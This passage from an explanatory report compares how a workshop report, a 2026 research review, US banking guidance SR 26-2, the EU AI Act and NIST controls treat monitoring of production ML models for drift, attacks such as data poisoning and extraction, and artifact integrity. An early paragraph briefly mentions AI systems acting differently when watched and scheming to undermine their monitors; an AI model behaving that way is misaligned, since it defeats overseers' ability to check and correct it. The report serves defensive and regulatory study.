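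Security took up a larger share of the papers than of the workshop discussions, which suggests that researchers write about attacks more than practitioners talk about them. The report lists five challenges specific to functionality, including drift detection, and one specific to security. This count slightly understates the security challenges, because Rao and colleagues put incident and vulnerability reporting among the challenges that all six categories share.

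The single security challenge concerns AI systems that behave differently when they know someone is monitoring them, so it too is not about outside attackers. The two quotations that illustrate the category are about whether a model is scheming or trying to undermine its monitors. No similar quotation covers finding a customer who is copying the model or committing fraud against it. The workshops took place before Anthropic and OpenAI published their accounts of distillation campaigns, so the same people might pay more attention to attackers today.

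One participant also complained that it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. Others asked who was responsible for fixing incidents and where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software vulnerability. NIST leaves these questions open.

### A 2026 review of the research

In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed research on putting principles such as fairness and accountability into practice in live systems. They searched six databases, screened 2,131 records and kept 29, then added 15 from citation searches and recent conferences, for a total of 44 studies. The two screeners often disagreed about which papers to include. Their agreement on the full texts was 0.28, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, so another team might have chosen quite different studies.

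Nirujan and colleagues define monitoring to include hostile inputs and bias against demographic groups. The monitors they describe mainly detect drift, using the population stability index, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test or the maximum mean discrepancy. They discuss attackers less often. One system reports how robust a model is to crafted inputs, and two others include security checks before deployment. None of the monitors they describe compares a customer's requests with earlier ones to find an attack in progress.

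The research also concentrates on the later stages of a model's life. A chart that sorts the studies by theme and stage has 34 entries for deployment and 30 for monitoring, compared with 11 for collecting data and one for labelling it. Data poisoning often happens at those two early stages.

The review covers artifacts better. Several systems combine the digests of the data, code, settings and weights in a Merkle tree and store the root in a ledger, so others can detect later changes.

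Few of the 44 studies tested their methods over a long period in real production. Developers have also been slow to adopt the tools that exist. Nirujan and colleagues cite an analysis of 53,925 open-source projects in which tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for detecting drift. Another analysis found that 85 projects using software libraries for fairness, privacy or explaining predictions rarely logged fairness measurements. Banks keep their production code private, so open-source projects may understate what banks do. But these 85 teams had already installed the libraries, so cost or ignorance is a poor explanation for the missing measurements, and probably nobody had asked for them.

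### US banking guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011. The new guidance describes monitoring without mentioning attackers. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a profitable model that treats one group badly would not obviously count as risky. Other laws deal with discrimination in lending.

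SR 26-2 calls it common practice for banks to keep an inventory of their models, with enough information to understand the models' risks individually and together. It doesn't call for digests or signatures. SR 11-7 came closer to Hall's advice on artifacts, because it directed banks to let only approved people change model code and to log every change for audit. The sections on monitoring and controls in SR 26-2 have no such instruction. General information security rules still cover banks' code, but a model-risk team that works only from SR 26-2 has less reason to check that code.

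The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and expects each bank to work out suitable controls for them. Another exclusion is software that follows fixed rules without any statistical theory behind it. This could include a program that turns scores into decisions, which is where Hall's insider would hide a rule. In one of Leest and colleagues' sessions, a bank engineer estimated that the bank had about a hundred times as many rules as models.

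The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they add that they may still act against a bank that breaks the law or becomes unsafe because it manages its models badly.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring, to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour or output. Where appropriate, the developer must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with model components, inputs crafted to cause errors, and attempts to extract confidential data.

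Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the developer and the organisation that uses the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is short for some of the problems in earlier sections. A bank usually waits a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted, and Google took 19 months to discover Ding's uploads. Banks keep their logs under financial-services record-keeping rules, which often require a longer period.

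Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include resistance to attack, so monitoring only for drift would not fully meet this duty. Developers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning about them. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

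The European Commission proposed postponing these duties, among others, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025. Developers of these models must protect both the model and the computers it runs on, including against theft of the model's weights.

### NIST's security controls

NIST also publishes a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies use it voluntarily. It was written for computer systems of all kinds, but much of it fits model artifacts. The controls include inventories of components, least privilege, integrity checks on software, records of where components came from, audit logs, and monitoring for attacks. The catalogue gives little guidance on customers who extract a model through valid requests.

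In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays" that would select and adapt these controls for AI. Separate overlays would cover generative models, predictive models such as credit scorecards, single agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI systems. The overlay for predictive models could give a bank a list of security measures for the model and its files, which SR 26-2 does not provide.

| | Drift | Attacks on the model | Files and records | Legal force |
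|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Yes | Not mentioned under monitoring | Model inventory and documentation | Guidance for banks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, through performance monitoring | Yes, by name | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Law, with fines |
| NIST SP 800-53 | No | Through general security monitoring | Inventory, integrity checks and audit logs | Required for US federal agencies |

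A bank that operates in both the United States and Europe may therefore have to combine all three. The joint advisory on distillation is more specific about the signs of an attack, but it covers only one kind.

None of these documents sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-positive rate. If one bank's monitor caught 90% of evasion attempts and another's caught 5%, both banks could show an inspector a monitor, a log and a written policy. The inspector would have to run test attacks to find out which monitor worked better.
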